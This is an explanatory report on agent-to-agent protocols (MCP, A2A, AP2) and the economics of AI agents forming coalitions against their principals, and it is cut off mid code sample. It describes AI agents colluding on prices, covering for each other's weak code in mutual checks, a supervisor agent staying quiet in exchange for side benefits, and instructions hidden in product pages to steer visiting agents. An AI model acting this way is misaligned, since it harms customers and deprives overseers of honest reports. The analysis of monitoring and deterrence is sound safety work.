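# Agent-to-agent protocols, cheap coordination, and safeguards against coalitions of AI agents

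## What agent protocols are, and what it means for agents to form a coalition

Agent protocols are technical standards that let AI agents from different companies find each other, exchange work and pay. The main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data; Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent give work to another; and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets a shop check that a customer authorised an agent's purchase. These protocols make it easier for agents to coordinate, which involves finding each other, reaching an agreement, checking performance, settling payment and enforcing the terms. Two agents that can easily finish a useful job together may also be able to easily reach a deal that the people behind them would not have wanted.

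An agent is a language model in a software loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, describes how the loop runs. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. Unlike a chatbot that answers a single prompt, which has no such loop, an agent can detect that an attempt failed and try something else. The software around the model turns its text into actions and can hold an action back until a person approves it.

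An agent's principal is the person or group it acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for individuals and groups alike. The originating company is the company that built or deployed the agent and answers for its conduct. A bank that runs its own agent on its own invoices is both principal and originating company. Often, though, different parties hold the two roles. For example, a shopper may use an assistant from a technology firm to buy from a shop whose sales agent comes from a supplier. Reid and colleagues describe a market of such suppliers, which let an organisation buy in agents without any expertise of its own. A single sale between two agents can therefore involve four parties whose interests may not coincide.

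### What the protocols are for

MCP connects an agent to its tools. Developers used to write a separate connector for each source they wanted a model to read, such as a firm's files, messages or customer database. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offers one standard to replace them. The owner of a data source sets up an MCP server, and any application that supports the protocol can connect to it. Anthropic launched MCP with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems.

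A2A connects an agent to another agent that does its own planning and very likely has a different owner. In the hiring example in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025), a manager asks an agent for candidates, that agent turns to specialised agents to source them, and another agent later handles the background checks. An agent advertises its skills in a file called an Agent Card so that others can find it. The two agents need not share memory, tools or context, an arrangement engineers call opaque execution. This suits companies that want to work together without opening their systems to one another. It also means that a customer's agent sees the other agent's answer but not how that agent reached it. A2A does not describe what the other vendor's agent calls inside its own process, according to a builder's guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the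 industry body that now hosts both MCP and A2A.

Neither of these protocols covers payments, which have separate standards such as AP2. Card and bank systems assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website, as AP2's documentation explains, and that assumption fails when an agent buys on its own. The law firm summary Loeb & Loeb's *The Rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) lists the questions that AP2 is meant to settle: whether the user allowed the purchase, whether the request matches what the user intended, and who is liable if something goes wrong. AP2 addresses these with mandates, which are signed records of what the user permitted, and it works with cards, bank transfers and stablecoins. It is available as an extension of A2A. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a shopping agent and a merchant's agent discuss products,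 prices and delivery over A2A, and AP2 supplies the authorisation to pay.

### From KQML to a common foundation

The idea of a common language for software agents dates back at least to the early 1990s, when researchers developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). Each KQML message carried a label, called a "performative", that showed the sender's purpose. As *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) explains, an agent used "tell" to change the receiver's beliefs and "achieve" to change its goals. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, developed its own language, FIPA-ACL, in response to criticisms of KQML. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) dates FIPA-ACL's ratification to 2000, while other accounts date the standard to 2002.

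FIPA-ACL attached formal conditions to every type of message, defined in terms of the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions. According to *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), an agent that complied strictly could send a message only if the conditions for it held. This made the language precise but hard to use. The 2025 survey says FIPA-ACL hardly spread beyond universities and defence projects, which it attributes to verbose encodings and the work of maintaining shared vocabularies. MCP and A2A give up much of the precision and remove much of the work of joining. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts the older language's logical definitions with the newer protocols' plain structured descriptions, which a language model interprets and which travel over ordinary web connections.

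Anthropic released MCP as an open standard in November 2024. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than fifty partner companies and presented it as a complement to MCP. On 23 June 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, took over A2A and promised to keep it neutral between vendors. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding members.

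IBM launched a rival, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a month before A2A appeared, and merged it into A2A in August 2025. *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) reports that IBM's team stopped active development of ACP and took a seat on A2A's technical steering committee. The committee then had members from eight companies, all large technology firms. Several sell competing agents, which is why neutrality between vendors mattered so much to them. Shoppers and small businesses, the likely principals of many agents, had no seat.

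In December 2025, MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation formed around projects from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Version 1.0 of A2A, which Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) calls the first stable version, came out in March 2026. It introduced signed Agent Cards, so a caller can verify cryptographically whose card it is reading. In July 2026, MCP had its largest overhaul since launch, according to McCaffrey's *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). Among other changes, its maintainers now guarantee at least twelve months between a feature's formal deprecation and its removal. The Agentic AI Foundation accepted A2A as well in August 2026, so anyone who wants a safeguard written into either standard can now approach the same foundation. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes the two standards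 as layers of one stack, with MCP running "vertically" from an agent down to its tools and A2A "horizontally" between peers.

### Coalition and collusion

A coalition is two or more agents acting together in a way that at least one of their principals would reject if they knew about it. Collusion is a coalition among agents that are supposed to compete, as when two sellers' agents keep a price high.

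Hammond and colleagues classify collusion as one of the ways a group of agents can fail. Agents may fail to work together, whether they have the same goal (miscoordination) or different goals (conflict). In a market, working together can itself be the failure (collusion). Their report notes that collusion has no universal definition, and that the word usually means secret cooperation that harms somebody outside the group. It may be explicit, when the parties communicate, or tacit, when they do not.

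Hammond and colleagues explain why AI agents fit this description badly. It is hard to say that simple systems, such as trading algorithms, intend to collude, and existing law may not cover what the agents do. Explicit and tacit collusion are also harder to tell apart when agents can communicate in ways very unlike human speech. And the textbook cases concern rivals who would gain by ceasing to compete, whereas two AI agents may have had compatible interests from the start and still cooperate in a way that nobody wanted. Hammond and colleagues therefore use a wide definition, "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". This is close to the definition of a coalition, except that it leaves open who must find the cooperation unwanted, while the definition of a coalition specifies the principals.

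This definition does not require secrecy, and critics may find it too loose. In a discussion of the forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, one reader objects that collusion is a secret agreement, and that agents willing to tell an outsider what they are doing are cooperating. Secrecy is a useful warning sign, but requiring it would exclude too much, because an agent can leave a complete record of a bad bargain that its principal never opens. The words "if informed" cover this case.

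Price-fixing raises another problem for the definition. A company may be pleased that its agent has helped to raise prices across a market. It would have to reject the arrangement if it meant to obey competition law, and its customers lose whether or not it approves. Sellers don't need an agent protocol to fix prices. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers interpreted the rise as a sign that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude.

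Reid and colleagues use words like "collude" and "agree" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without making any claim about the agents' understanding or intent. The definition of a coalition likewise requires only the behaviour and its effects.

### Ana's chair

Suppose Ana needs a chair and lets her shopping agent, built by company A, spend up to $1,000. An $800 chair would do. The shop's sales agent, built by company B, offers a chair at $980, and Ana's agent accepts within seconds without asking for anything cheaper. Each company scores its agent on completed deals. A longer exchange might have brought up the $800 chair, but it might also have ended without a sale, and then neither agent would have scored.

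Ana is $180 worse off than if she had bought the cheaper chair, minus whatever extra the better chair is worth to her. If she would pay $50 extra for the armrests, her loss is $130. The shop gains, at least until she returns the chair. Company A gets a better score but may lose Ana as a customer if she finds out. Ana would have rejected the purchase, but she authorised it by setting a limit that covers $980, so checking the payment against that limit would find nothing wrong.

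Ana's case could be a coalition or just a bad shopping agent. Hammond and colleagues leave out of their study any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. One way to apply the same rule here is to show her agent an ordinary web page that lists both chairs. If it still pays $980, company A's agent is bad at shopping and the sales agent hardly matters. If it picks the $800 chair from the page but takes the $980 one from the sales agent, the harm comes from the interaction between the two agents. Real cases will often involve both causes.

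The shop can lose too. Suppose Ana wants the $980 chair enough to pay full price. Her agent asks for a discount without giving a reason, and the sales agent immediately takes $100 off to close the deal, although the shop allows discounts only to match a rival's offer. Both agents get credit for the deal and Ana is delighted, but the shop gets $100 less for a sale it would have made anyway.

Most dealings between agents are instead honest delegation, the everyday work that Google and its partners designed A2A for. Ana's agent, for example, might ask a carrier's agent what delivery costs and give it her postcode. She never reads the exchange, but she wouldn't object to it if she did.

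An attack by an outsider can cost Ana as much as a coalition can. A stranger might hide an instruction in the product description that tells any visiting agent to buy the most expensive chair, or might pose as the shop. The attacker in these cases is neither agent's principal, and the defences are to verify identities and to distrust text from unknown sources. Verifying identities would not have saved Ana $180 in the coalition case, because both agents were who they claimed to be.

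Agents can also produce a bad joint outcome by mistake, without any shared advantage. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook, which served neither seller. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Although both models had the same aim, they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Better communication would probably help such a pair, but it might equally help two agents pursue a joint aim that their principals would reject.

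Several kinds of evidence help show how serious the danger is. Economic theory can predict how easier coordination changes incentives, given assumptions about who knows what and who gains. The specifications show what a protocol permits and requires, though deployed systems often do more than that and sometimes less. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by changing only an agent's instructions or whether anyone is watching, but they use artificial markets and models that are soon outdated. Hammond and colleagues judged in early 2025 that most work on AI collusion was either speculative or confined to simple settings. Observation of systems in use would be the most convincing evidence, but there is little of it. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that A2A is in production in several industries, while Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers and financial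 firms, had by mid-2026 not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Legal and institutional analysis can establish who has the power to demand a safeguard, whether or not anyone has used that power.

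## What economic theory says about cheaper coordination

Economists have treated coordination as a cost since Ronald Coase asked why companies exist. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that prices direct resources between firms, while managers direct them within a firm. He argued that firms exist because using the market is costly, and that nobody would need managers if it were free. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) lists two of his examples of these costs: finding out what the prices are, and negotiating a separate contract for each transaction. A firm saves on both by replacing many short contracts with a few long ones.

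In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986; full article 1987), Malone, Yates and Benjamin asked how computers would change this balance. An outside supplier can spread its equipment over many customers, so buying tends to lower production costs. But the buyer has to learn about possible suppliers and guard against dishonest ones, which raises coordination costs. Suppose a company can make a part for $100 plus $10 of coordination, or buy it for $80 plus $40 of coordination. Making it is cheaper, at $110 against $120. If computers halve both coordination costs, making it costs $105 and buying it costs $100. Malone and colleagues therefore expected companies to buy more and make less. They pointed to airlines, where computerised reservation systems raised travel agents' share of bookings from 35% to 70%.

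But AI agents could also make firms larger. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that cheap coordination lets one firm manage many different lines of business. They describe a model in which an economy of specialised firms suddenly turns into one with a few very large firms. So theory doesn't settle how much of the agents' work will be between firms.

### The parts of coordination cost

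Two agents that do business across company lines face six costs, and the protocols lower some of them much more than others.

| Part | What it takes | What the protocols supply | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding an agent that can do the job | Agent Cards with skills and an address | Judging whether the skills are real |
| Identification | Knowing whose agent it is | Signed Agent Cards | Judging whether its owner deserves trust |
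| Bargaining | Agreeing on terms | A common message format | The bargaining itself |
| Monitoring | Checking that the other side performs | Progress messages and finished results | Seeing how the other agent did the work |
| Payment | Paying with proof of authority | AP2 mandates | Judging whether the purchase was wise |
| Enforcement | Making a party that breaks its promise pay | Signed records that can serve as evidence | Refunds, courts and reputations |

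The protocols help most with search, identification and payment. Bargaining becomes cheaper mainly because a language model can do it. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, imagine a novelist whose agent offers her book to other agents for commercial use at ten cents. A human negotiator would cost more than the licence earns. In their scheme, the agents settle a price from terms that their owners set in advance, and software withholds the book from anyone who has not accepted. Standard protocols let the agents find each other, which is the only one of these savings that comes from the protocols.

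Before two agents can do any of this, developers have to connect them. Thirty agents form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, so developers must write 435 adapters if every pair needs its own. With a common standard, they need only 30 implementations, one for each agent. Adding a thirty-first agent would require 30 more adapters without the standard, or one more implementation with it.

The figure of 435 is an upper limit, because few agents need to talk to all the others. If each of the thirty works with only two partners, there are 30 pairs, and the standard saves no connections. The saving is largest for agents that deal with many strangers, such as a shopping agent that visits hundreds of shops. Developers also pay for the connection only once, after which agents can use it equally cheaply for honest and dishonest deals.

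### The Coasean singularity

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, make the fullest economic case for agents as market participants. They start from the costs Coase identified, which are those of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance. An agent may be able to do all of this for very little once it has been built. People will use agents to make better decisions than their own, or to make similar or even worse ones with much less effort. If Ana values an hour of her time at $30, she might sensibly accept an agent that saves her an hour but overpays by $20, though not one that overpays by $180.

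Agents should also change how people bargain. Standard bargaining models assume that both sides are impatient, because human time is scarce. An agent's main limit is computing power, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them early. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that begins negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Ana's agent bargained impatiently instead, because its score depended on completed deals. That was a poor choice of score, because a principal usually does best with a negotiator who is less desperate to agree, a classic result on delegation that Hadfield and Koh recall. They also warn that if everyone sends a stubborn negotiator, many worthwhile deals will fail.

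The larger promise of agents is to make possible markets that people could not run by hand. Economists have long known an algorithm that matches workers to employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. It requires each participant to rank all the options, which is tedious with fifty employers and impractical with thousands. According to Shahidi and colleagues, an agent that knows its principal's preferences could write the ranking.

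Shahidi and colleagues have substantial reservations, and they leave the net effect on welfare as a question for evidence. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive many more applications and may find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers may respond to clever shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. The internet left most price differences between shops in place, though many economists had expected it to remove them. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because customers who find exactly what they like care less about price. An increase in total gains also doesn't determine who receives them.

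They also worry about who supplies the agent. A shopper may bring her own or use one supplied by the platform where she shops. The platform's agent has better information about the shop but may steer her towards what the platform wants to sell. Malone and colleagues describe a similar bias in airline reservation systems. United's first system let travel agents book only United flights, and American Airlines responded with a system that showed every airline but listed its own flights first. Other airlines and the US regulator eventually forced both companies to drop the bias. Malone and colleagues expected competition and law to correct biased electronic markets in other industries too. However, bias may be harder to spot in a conversation between two agents than in a list of flights that anyone can read, because the conversation may have no human reader.

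### When a coalition pays

Cheaper coordination also applies to deals that a principal would reject. A coalition is worth forming when

G − C − pF > 0

where G is the joint gain to its members, C is their coordination cost, p is the probability that somebody detects them, and F is the penalty if that happens. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, explain the purpose of the penalty in the same way: it should push the expected payoff from collusion below the payoff from compliance.

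Suppose a coalition's joint gain is 20 and the penalty if it is caught is 100. If coordination costs 25, the coalition loses 5 even if it is never caught. If coordination costs 1, the members gain 19 before any penalty, so the coalition is profitable on average unless the chance of detection reaches 19%. Principals who could once rely on the cost of coordination to deter coalitions now have to catch nearly one in five. If they can catch only one in ten, the penalty has to rise to 190 to provide the same deterrence.

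Cheaper coordination benefits small schemes most. If coordination costs $25, a scheme worth less than $25 isn't worthwhile. If it costs $1, a scheme worth $2 becomes attractive when detection is unlikely enough. The result could be many petty coalitions, and few companies would pay to investigate a $2 loss.

The example probably exaggerates the fall in C, because a coalition has costs that an honest deal does not. An Agent Card lists an agent's skills but not its willingness to cheat its principal, so finding a partner for a bad deal is still hard. The partners may have to hide what they are doing, and no court will enforce a bargain to fix prices. Ana's case avoids all these costs because the two agents met for an ordinary sale, neither hid anything, and the payment completed the bargain. Coalitions of this type have the most to gain from a protocol.

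The size of F is also uncertain. A fine falls on a company, and the agent has no reason to avoid it unless training or instructions give it one. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer can replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy to escape its bad reputation at almost no cost. They consider whether leniency could work better. Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess, which gives every member a reason to fear that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest that a platform could likewise spare the first agent that reports a collusive pattern and hands over its logs. Such a rule raises p in the condition above without requiring the platform to find the coalition itself.

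### Keeping a supervisor honest

If a company uses one agent to check another's work, the two could form a coalition. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analysed the same problem among people. In its model, a principal employs a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the worker wants hidden, for instance that the job was easy and the pay too generous, and can conceal this evidence but not forge it. The worker may therefore offer a side contract that gives the supervisor a share of the worker's gain in return for staying quiet.

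Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole later applied the same reasoning to regulated firms and the agencies that oversee them. Their work gives a minimum price for honesty. Suppose the worker stands to lose 100 if the supervisor reports the evidence. Bribes are awkward to pay and may have to take the form of gifts or favours, which are worth less to the person who gets them than they cost the person who gives them. Let λ measure this friction, so that the worker must spend 1 + λ to give the supervisor a benefit of 1. The worker will spend at most 100, so the supervisor can gain at most 100/(1 + λ) by staying quiet. To keep the supervisor honest, the principal must offer at least that much for a damaging report:

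reward ≥ stake / (1 + λ)

The reward must be at least 50 when λ = 1 and about 91 when λ = 0.1. If bribes become effortless, the reward approaches the whole stake, and the principal gives up nearly everything that the report saves. The principal pays only when the supervisor produces evidence, so the average cost may be much lower. The principal can also reduce the stake by giving the worker less to gain from hiding the truth, but this often weakens the worker's incentive to work well.

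For AI agents, the important question is how large λ is. A protocol that lets any two agents exchange messages and money could reduce it. But an AP2 payment leaves a signed record, which makes it a poor way to pay a bribe. Agents may also have no use for money. Hadfield and Koh observe that informal bargains between people depend on the ability to pay each other, whereas developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served.

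Two agents could still trade favours that count towards their goals. Suppose two coding agents check each other's work, and their company scores each on how much of its work passes. Each can pass the other's weak code and expect the same in return. Doing the favour doesn't lower the giver's own score, so λ is close to zero and a reward for honest reports would have to match almost the full value of a pass. A simpler remedy is to stop them from checking each other. Tirole's model also assumes that both sides will honour the side contract, which agents that meet only once may have no way to ensure.

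### Sellers who meet again and again

Sellers who agree on a high price have to trust each other too, because each could earn more by undercutting the rest. The agreement can last if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose n identical sellers offer the same product, and customers always buy from the cheapest. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price, they share a total profit of Π each period, so each earns Π/n. A seller who charges slightly less gets every customer and earns almost Π, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, and nobody makes a profit again.

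Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient seller has a high δ. Keeping to the agreement is worth

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/n) / (1 − δ)

Cheating is worth Π. The agreement holds if (Π/n)/(1 − δ) is at least Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Larger groups are harder to hold together because each member gets a smaller share of the profit but could still take all of it for one period. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found a similar pattern among language-model sellers, which took longer to collude as their number grew and, with five sellers, never did within 1,000 rounds.

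The threshold is easy to reach when sellers change their prices often. A seller who discounts the future at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.9997 from one day to the next. According to the formula, that could sustain an agreement among more than 3,000 sellers who set prices daily. A cartel that large is implausible, which suggests that something other than impatience usually prevents collusion.

George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) identified a better candidate: colluders can punish only the cheating that they can observe. A sensible cheater does not announce a lower price. It offers secret discounts to a few customers, and a rival who loses some sales cannot easily tell whether the cause is a discount or bad luck. To see the effect of delay, suppose that a cheater takes the whole market as before but that its rivals need T periods to respond. The condition becomes

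δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n

The hypothetical cartel of 3,000 daily sellers would collapse if its members took two days rather than one to respond to cheating. A group of twenty could tolerate a delay of about six months. Large groups therefore need to spot a cheater almost immediately, while small ones have time to investigate.

Stigler thought that public tenders suited colluders particularly well, because officials open the sealed bids in public and everyone learns who offered what. Idowu and colleagues report the seemingly opposite advice that governments should prefer sealed bids to open auctions, because sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others without immediate detection. Both can be true, because secrecy before the decision makes cheating tempting, while publishing the bids afterwards lets the cartel punish the cheater at the next tender. In ordinary markets, published prices can help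 sellers watch each other, and an agent that checks every rival's price each minute would detect cheating sooner. Opaque execution does not prevent this, because sellers can watch each other's prices without seeing each other's reasoning.

Software may also make cooperation possible without repeated dealings. Hadfield and Koh describe agents that can read each other's code before they act. A seller could then use a program that charges a high price if the other seller's program is identical and a low price otherwise. Two copies of this program would both charge the high price, even in a single encounter, and neither seller could gain by switching to a program that undercuts the other. A2A does not require agents to show each other their code, so the protocol alone would not be enough for this method. But two sellers that buy their agents from the same supplier may still end up with copies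 of the same agent. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a supplier could sell agents that together keep prices high, without any agreement between the sellers.

### What could keep coalitions rare

Cheap coordination also helps customers and new competitors, and this may matter more than the help it gives colluders. Hadfield and Koh expect that agents with low search costs could make sellers compete harder. If most shoppers have agents that compare every shop in seconds, a shop that breaks a price agreement wins customers at once, which makes cheating more tempting. A new seller can use the same protocols to reach those shoppers, and the colluders must either include it or lose sales to it. Jurcys and Fenwick mention that "hyper-switching", in which agents constantly look for and move to better options, could break up otherwise stable cooperation. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning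 Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a related criticism, that simple experiments may overstate how long collusion would last in markets with many firms or fast-changing conditions. The paper still argues for certification, partly on the grounds that simplified settings are more likely to understate collusion than to overstate it.

Switching shops protects Ana from an expensive shop, but it does little to protect her from a poor agent. If her agent accepts the first offer it receives, cheaper shops will not help her. She would have to switch agents, and to do that she needs to know how well hers performs. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for this information, and they expect suppliers to try to game the tests.

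Checking agents is becoming cheaper too. In the earlier example, the chance of detection had to reach 19%. If a company uses a second model to check one conversation in four, and the model detects 80% of the coalitions in those conversations, the chance of detection is 20%. No company could afford to have people check that many. Idowu and colleagues describe regulators who already use software to screen bids in electricity markets and public tenders for signs of collusion. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other agents that act very fast, though they note that agents might find ways to cheat that people cannot detect.

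False alarms limit how much this helps. Suppose a model reads 10,000 conversations, 10 of which involve coalitions. If it recognises 80% of the coalitions and wrongly flags 5% of the honest conversations, it finds 8 coalitions and raises about 500 false alarms. Somebody has to sort through the alarms, and a company that ignores most of them has a p much lower than the model's 80% detection rate. The checker also needs access to what the agents said and must not be part of the coalition.

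Another objection is that communication may not change what agents do. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and not binding. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 if both charge a high price and 5 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. Each earns more with the low price whatever the other does, so if they meet only once, neither has a reason to keep a promise to charge the high price. On this view, a protocol that lets them exchange promises has no effect on prices, however many promises they exchange.

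The objection is weaker when the sellers meet repeatedly. If δ is above the threshold, both competition and collusion are stable, and sellers who cannot talk may never move from competition to collusion. A few messages could be enough for them to agree on a price. The objection is also weak in Ana's case, because both agents score at the moment of sale and neither has to trust the other's promises.

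Finally, language-model agents may not weigh gains and penalties as these economic models assume. Hadfield and Koh report several experiments in which language models chose much as a textbook economic agent would, and other work that found the models' preferences unstable. In 2024 tests of strategic reasoning, the best model did only 33% better than guessing. Far more capable models have since replaced it, but an agent that reasons better may still pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded.

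This uncertainty affects which remedies make sense. Hadfield and Koh describe research on simpler trading and pricing programs, which learn by trial and error. In that research, high prices came from poor learning rather than from any calculation about future punishment. In one explanation, a program tries an aggressive strategy, loses money through bad luck and never tries it again. If this happens to every program, they all stop competing. A larger fine for collusion might not change such a program's behaviour, whereas forcing it to try lower prices more often could bring prices down.

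## How MCP and A2A let agents from different companies work together

The A2A and MCP specifications set out what a compatible agent has to send and accept, so they show which parts of coordination the protocols can make easier. They follow the internet standards convention in which "MUST" marks a requirement, "SHOULD" a recommendation that a developer may ignore for a good reason, and "MAY" a free choice. A safeguard that depends on an optional field is weak, because an agent that leaves the field out still complies. Some deployed agents may not follow even the requirements.

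Ana's search for a chair uses both protocols. Her shopping agent, from company A, is the A2A client, which sends requests. The shop's sales agent, from company B, is the A2A server, which carries them out. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* governs their conversation. Separately, the sales agent uses MCP to look up the shop's stock.

### Finding the sales agent

Ana's agent first fetches the shop's Agent Card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's builder's guide, the card has a fixed location on the shop's web domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Company A's developers therefore don't have to ask the shop where its agent is or how to connect to it.

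A card must give the agent's name, description, version, capabilities and skills, the formats it can read and write, and the addresses where it takes requests. Each skill is a short text, such as "recommends and sells office furniture", with a few keywords. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a published copy of the protocol's data definitions, describes skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at". The shop or its supplier writes the skill text, and the protocol does not test it. Naming the organisation that provides the agent is optional, so a valid card may leave out company B.

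The fixed location only helps if Ana's agent already knows the shop's domain. It needs a directory to find unfamiliar shops. The A2A Project's guide to discovery, written before version 1.0, describes directories for a single company's agents as well as public marketplaces, but notes that A2A has no standard way to query them. At the end of A2A's first year, the Linux Foundation still listed consolidating registry efforts as future work. Whoever runs a popular directory could also favour some shops over others, as the airlines did with their reservation systems.

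An agent may keep a second, extended card for authenticated callers, and may show different skills to different callers. A furniture shop could use this to offer bulk orders only to trade customers. This also limits what outsiders can learn from public cards, because two agents may offer each other services that neither lists publicly.

Next, Ana's agent chooses an interface. The card lists interfaces in the server's order of preference, each with an address, a protocol version and a binding, which is the format for sending messages. A2A's three official bindings are JSON-RPC, gRPC and HTTP with JSON. If company A's software supports any binding listed on the card, the two companies don't need to negotiate any more technical details.

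They do have to revise their implementations to keep up with new versions. A comparison by the Agentic AI Foundation shows that cards in version 0.3 gave a single address, whereas version 1.0 has the ordered list, and that the operation once named `message/send` is now `SendMessage`. A version 1.0 client must state its version with every request. A server must return an error if it does not support that version, and must treat a request with no version as 0.3. The shop can serve both versions side by side, but somebody has to maintain both.

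### Sending the request

Ana's agent can now send a message. With the plain HTTP binding, the body of a minimal request might look like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "text": "Please offer a desk chair with good back support, delivered this week. The budget is $1,000."
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The sender creates a unique `messageId`, which the server can use to recognise duplicates. The `role` shows the direction of the message, and `ROLE_USER` covers anything sent from client to server. It applies here even though Ana's agent wrote the message text and Ana may never see it.

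Each of the `parts` holds exactly one type of content: text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The structured data can take any form, because the core protocol has no standard field for a price or a delivery date. Unlike FIPA-ACL, A2A leaves interpretation to the language models, so a furniture shop and a shopping assistant can do business without first agreeing on a vocabulary.

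The agents may still misunderstand each other. The sales agent could take "delivered this week" to mean that the chair leaves the warehouse this week, or treat the $1,000 as a target when Ana meant it as a ceiling. The message also reveals her limit, which a careful buyer would keep to herself. Servers must validate their input, but they can only check that the part contains text, not whether Ana would have wanted her agent to send it.

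Free text also creates a security problem. The sales agent's model reads the customer's message to decide what to do next, and Ana's agent does the same with the shop's replies and probably the descriptions on the shop's card. A dishonest company can put misleading instructions in any of these places without breaking the format. Structured data is easier to check, because a program can reject any offer with a `price` above 1,000 but needs another language model to judge whether a paragraph contains a fair offer.

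### From request to offer

The sales agent can answer with a message or a task. A message completes the interaction, as A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains, while a task gives both sides something to track. *A2A protocol*, a guide on Google's developer forum, recommends plain messages while a customer is still finding out what an agent can do. Two agents can also settle important terms through messages, but then the protocol creates no task that anyone could look up later.

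Here the sales agent opens a task and generates a task identifier and a context identifier. The context identifier groups related tasks and messages into one conversation. The task may begin as "submitted" and then move to "working". It may then end as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", or pause because the server needs more input or authentication. Because these states are standard, the two companies don't have to devise their own signals for whether a job is still running.

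Suppose the sales agent needs to find out whether Ana wants armrests. It changes the task's state to "input required" and attaches the question. Ana's agent replies with a second message that includes the same task identifier, so the server can match the answer to the task. The official definition of this state refers to "additional user input", but the client can answer without asking the user. A2A allows Company A to program its agent either to pass such questions to Ana, who might then ask for something cheaper, or to guess the answer.

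The sales agent delivers its offer as an artifact, the A2A term for the output of a task. An artifact needs an identifier and at least one part, which might contain text such as "Chair with armrests, $980, delivery on Thursday". The task is now "completed", a status the server sets by its own assessment that the job is finished, which doesn't imply that the offer is good. A completed task accepts no more messages, but Ana's agent can start another task in the same context and ask for a lower price, so a second round of bargaining takes almost no extra effort. Ana's agent accepts the first offer anyway because company A scores it on completed deals, an incentive that no message format changes.

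A request normally returns only when the task ends or pauses. For longer jobs, such as a custom-built desk, the client can check the task's state from time to time, keep a connection open to receive events as they happen, or give the server a web address for push notifications. The server must attempt each push notification at least once but may give up after repeated failures. All three methods make progress easier to monitor, but a status of "working" doesn't show whether the sales agent is still comparing twenty chairs or has already picked the most expensive one.

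Streaming could also help a principal watch a task. A server may open several streams for one task, but every stream must carry the same events in the same order. The A2A Project suggests that several members of a team could follow a long job this way. Company A could give Ana a live view of her purchase if the shop's server supports streaming. She would see the offer arrive, but not the alternatives that the sales agent left out.

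### The stock check behind the offer

While the task was "working", the sales agent had to find out which chairs the shop had. It did so through an MCP server connected to the stock system. Under the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, its request might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_chairs",
    "arguments": {
      "max_price": 1000,
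      "quote_id": "q-5521"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "furniture-sales-agent",
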